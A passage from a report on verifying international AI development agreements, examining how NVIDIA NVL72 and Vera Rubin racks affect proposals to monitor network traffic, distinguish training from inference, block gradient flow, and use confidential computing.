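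The NVL72 also blurs the distinction Heim and colleagues draw between the two kinds of bandwidth, because each of its compute trays is a server. A provider that measured only the scale-out network would undercount traffic between servers, a figure the proposal treats as easy to collect. They did expect new hardware to change the patterns that identify a workload, and they recommended updating the methods accordingly.

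Most of the study's proposal still works on NVL72 racks. The study addresses training runs on tens of thousands of accelerators, which would fill more than a hundred racks and send plenty of traffic between them. Its simplest estimate of compute uses rental records and no network data.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses more doubt about the value of traffic within a server. The pattern of that traffic could reveal how a job splits the model, but both training and inference can involve splitting the model, so the pattern may not distinguish the two. If so, a regulator who can't observe NVLink loses little of the evidence needed to tell training from inference.

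The same report describes a way to prevent ordinary training on a cluster. Some chips would hold a model's early layers and others its later layers, and the network would let data flow only from the first set to the second, so the gradients needed for training could not travel back. According to the report, this would probably require custom networking equipment. With eight-GPU servers, an operator could install that equipment between servers. In an NVL72 rack, both sets of chips could share one NVLink domain, in which case NVIDIA would have to build the restriction into its switches.

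The proposals differ most over confidential computing. Heim and colleagues hope it will let developers prove facts about a training run without revealing their code or data. Baker and colleagues point out that network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier's secure cluster can get the keys. According to Cankaya, the operator usually has the keys to ordinary encryption and can supply them later. Confidential computing is designed to keep the keys from the operator, so rack-wide encryption on the Vera Rubin NVL72 could make a working NVLink tap almost useless for checking content. Baker and colleagues suggest using confidential mode only for occasional tests on a small fraction of the hardware, which would leave most of the traffic readable.
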